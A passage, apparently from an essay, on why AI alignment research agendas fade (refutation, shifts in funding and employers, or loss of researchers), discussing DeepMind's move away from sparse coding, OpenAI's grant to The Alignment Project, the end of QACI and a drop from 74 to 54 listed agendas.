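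|---|---|---|---|
| What came just before the fall | A result that independent groups repeated | A change in hiring, grants or access to models | A leader's departure or the end of a training programme |
| What former supporters think | They can name the result that changed their minds | Many keep the old view but work on something else | They keep the old view but have no students |
| Where people stopped the work | In most organisations at about the same time | First where the main employers or funders withdrew support | Wherever the last few people left |
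| What would bring the work back | New evidence | Money or jobs from elsewhere | Somebody who reads the old papers and starts again |

DeepMind's change of direction looks like agreement, but only within one team. There would be evidence of agreement across the field only if researchers at other organisations also gave up sparse coding for the same reason.

AI companies employ so many of the researchers that they could come to dominate the field. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorted the leading companies' published research by area and found signs that some approaches may progress slowly unless governments, philanthropists, academics or others support them. An approach could decline because it is of little use in the next product, even if nobody thinks it is wrong.

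OpenAI has put some money into preventing this. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* promises $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research, and says that no single organisation can make AGI safe. The money should help researchers outside the AI companies, though it also gives them another reason to depend on one of those companies.

Question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI) seems more likely to have ended because too few people worked on it than because it was refuted. It aimed to write down a goal entirely in mathematics, so that a system wouldn't have to interpret vague human concepts. Orthogonal, a European nonprofit founded to pursue it, expected significant progress within "months to years". The 2024 edition lists one output and, under critiques, "none found", and the 2025 edition has no entry for it. QACI had drawn some criticism in 2023,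 but nothing in the lists suggests that a decisive refutation ended the work. A short interview with its former researchers could settle the question.

A count can't show whether any of this is good for safety. Researchers can agree and still be wrong, especially if they all tested the same models. A large employer might sustain a valuable method that would otherwise have been abandoned. A group without successors might have had a bad idea, or a good one decades too early.

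The effect of cutting the list from 74 agendas to 54 would also depend on which twenty were dropped. Arb Research labels many of them by how difficult they assume alignment to be. It labels control as a method for the worst case, and in 2024 it labelled iterative alignment as one for the optimistic case. If all twenty were worst-case agendas, the field would have fewer options should alignment turn out to be very hard. Dropping twenty variations on a method that experiments had shown to be useless would instead give researchers more time for better methods.
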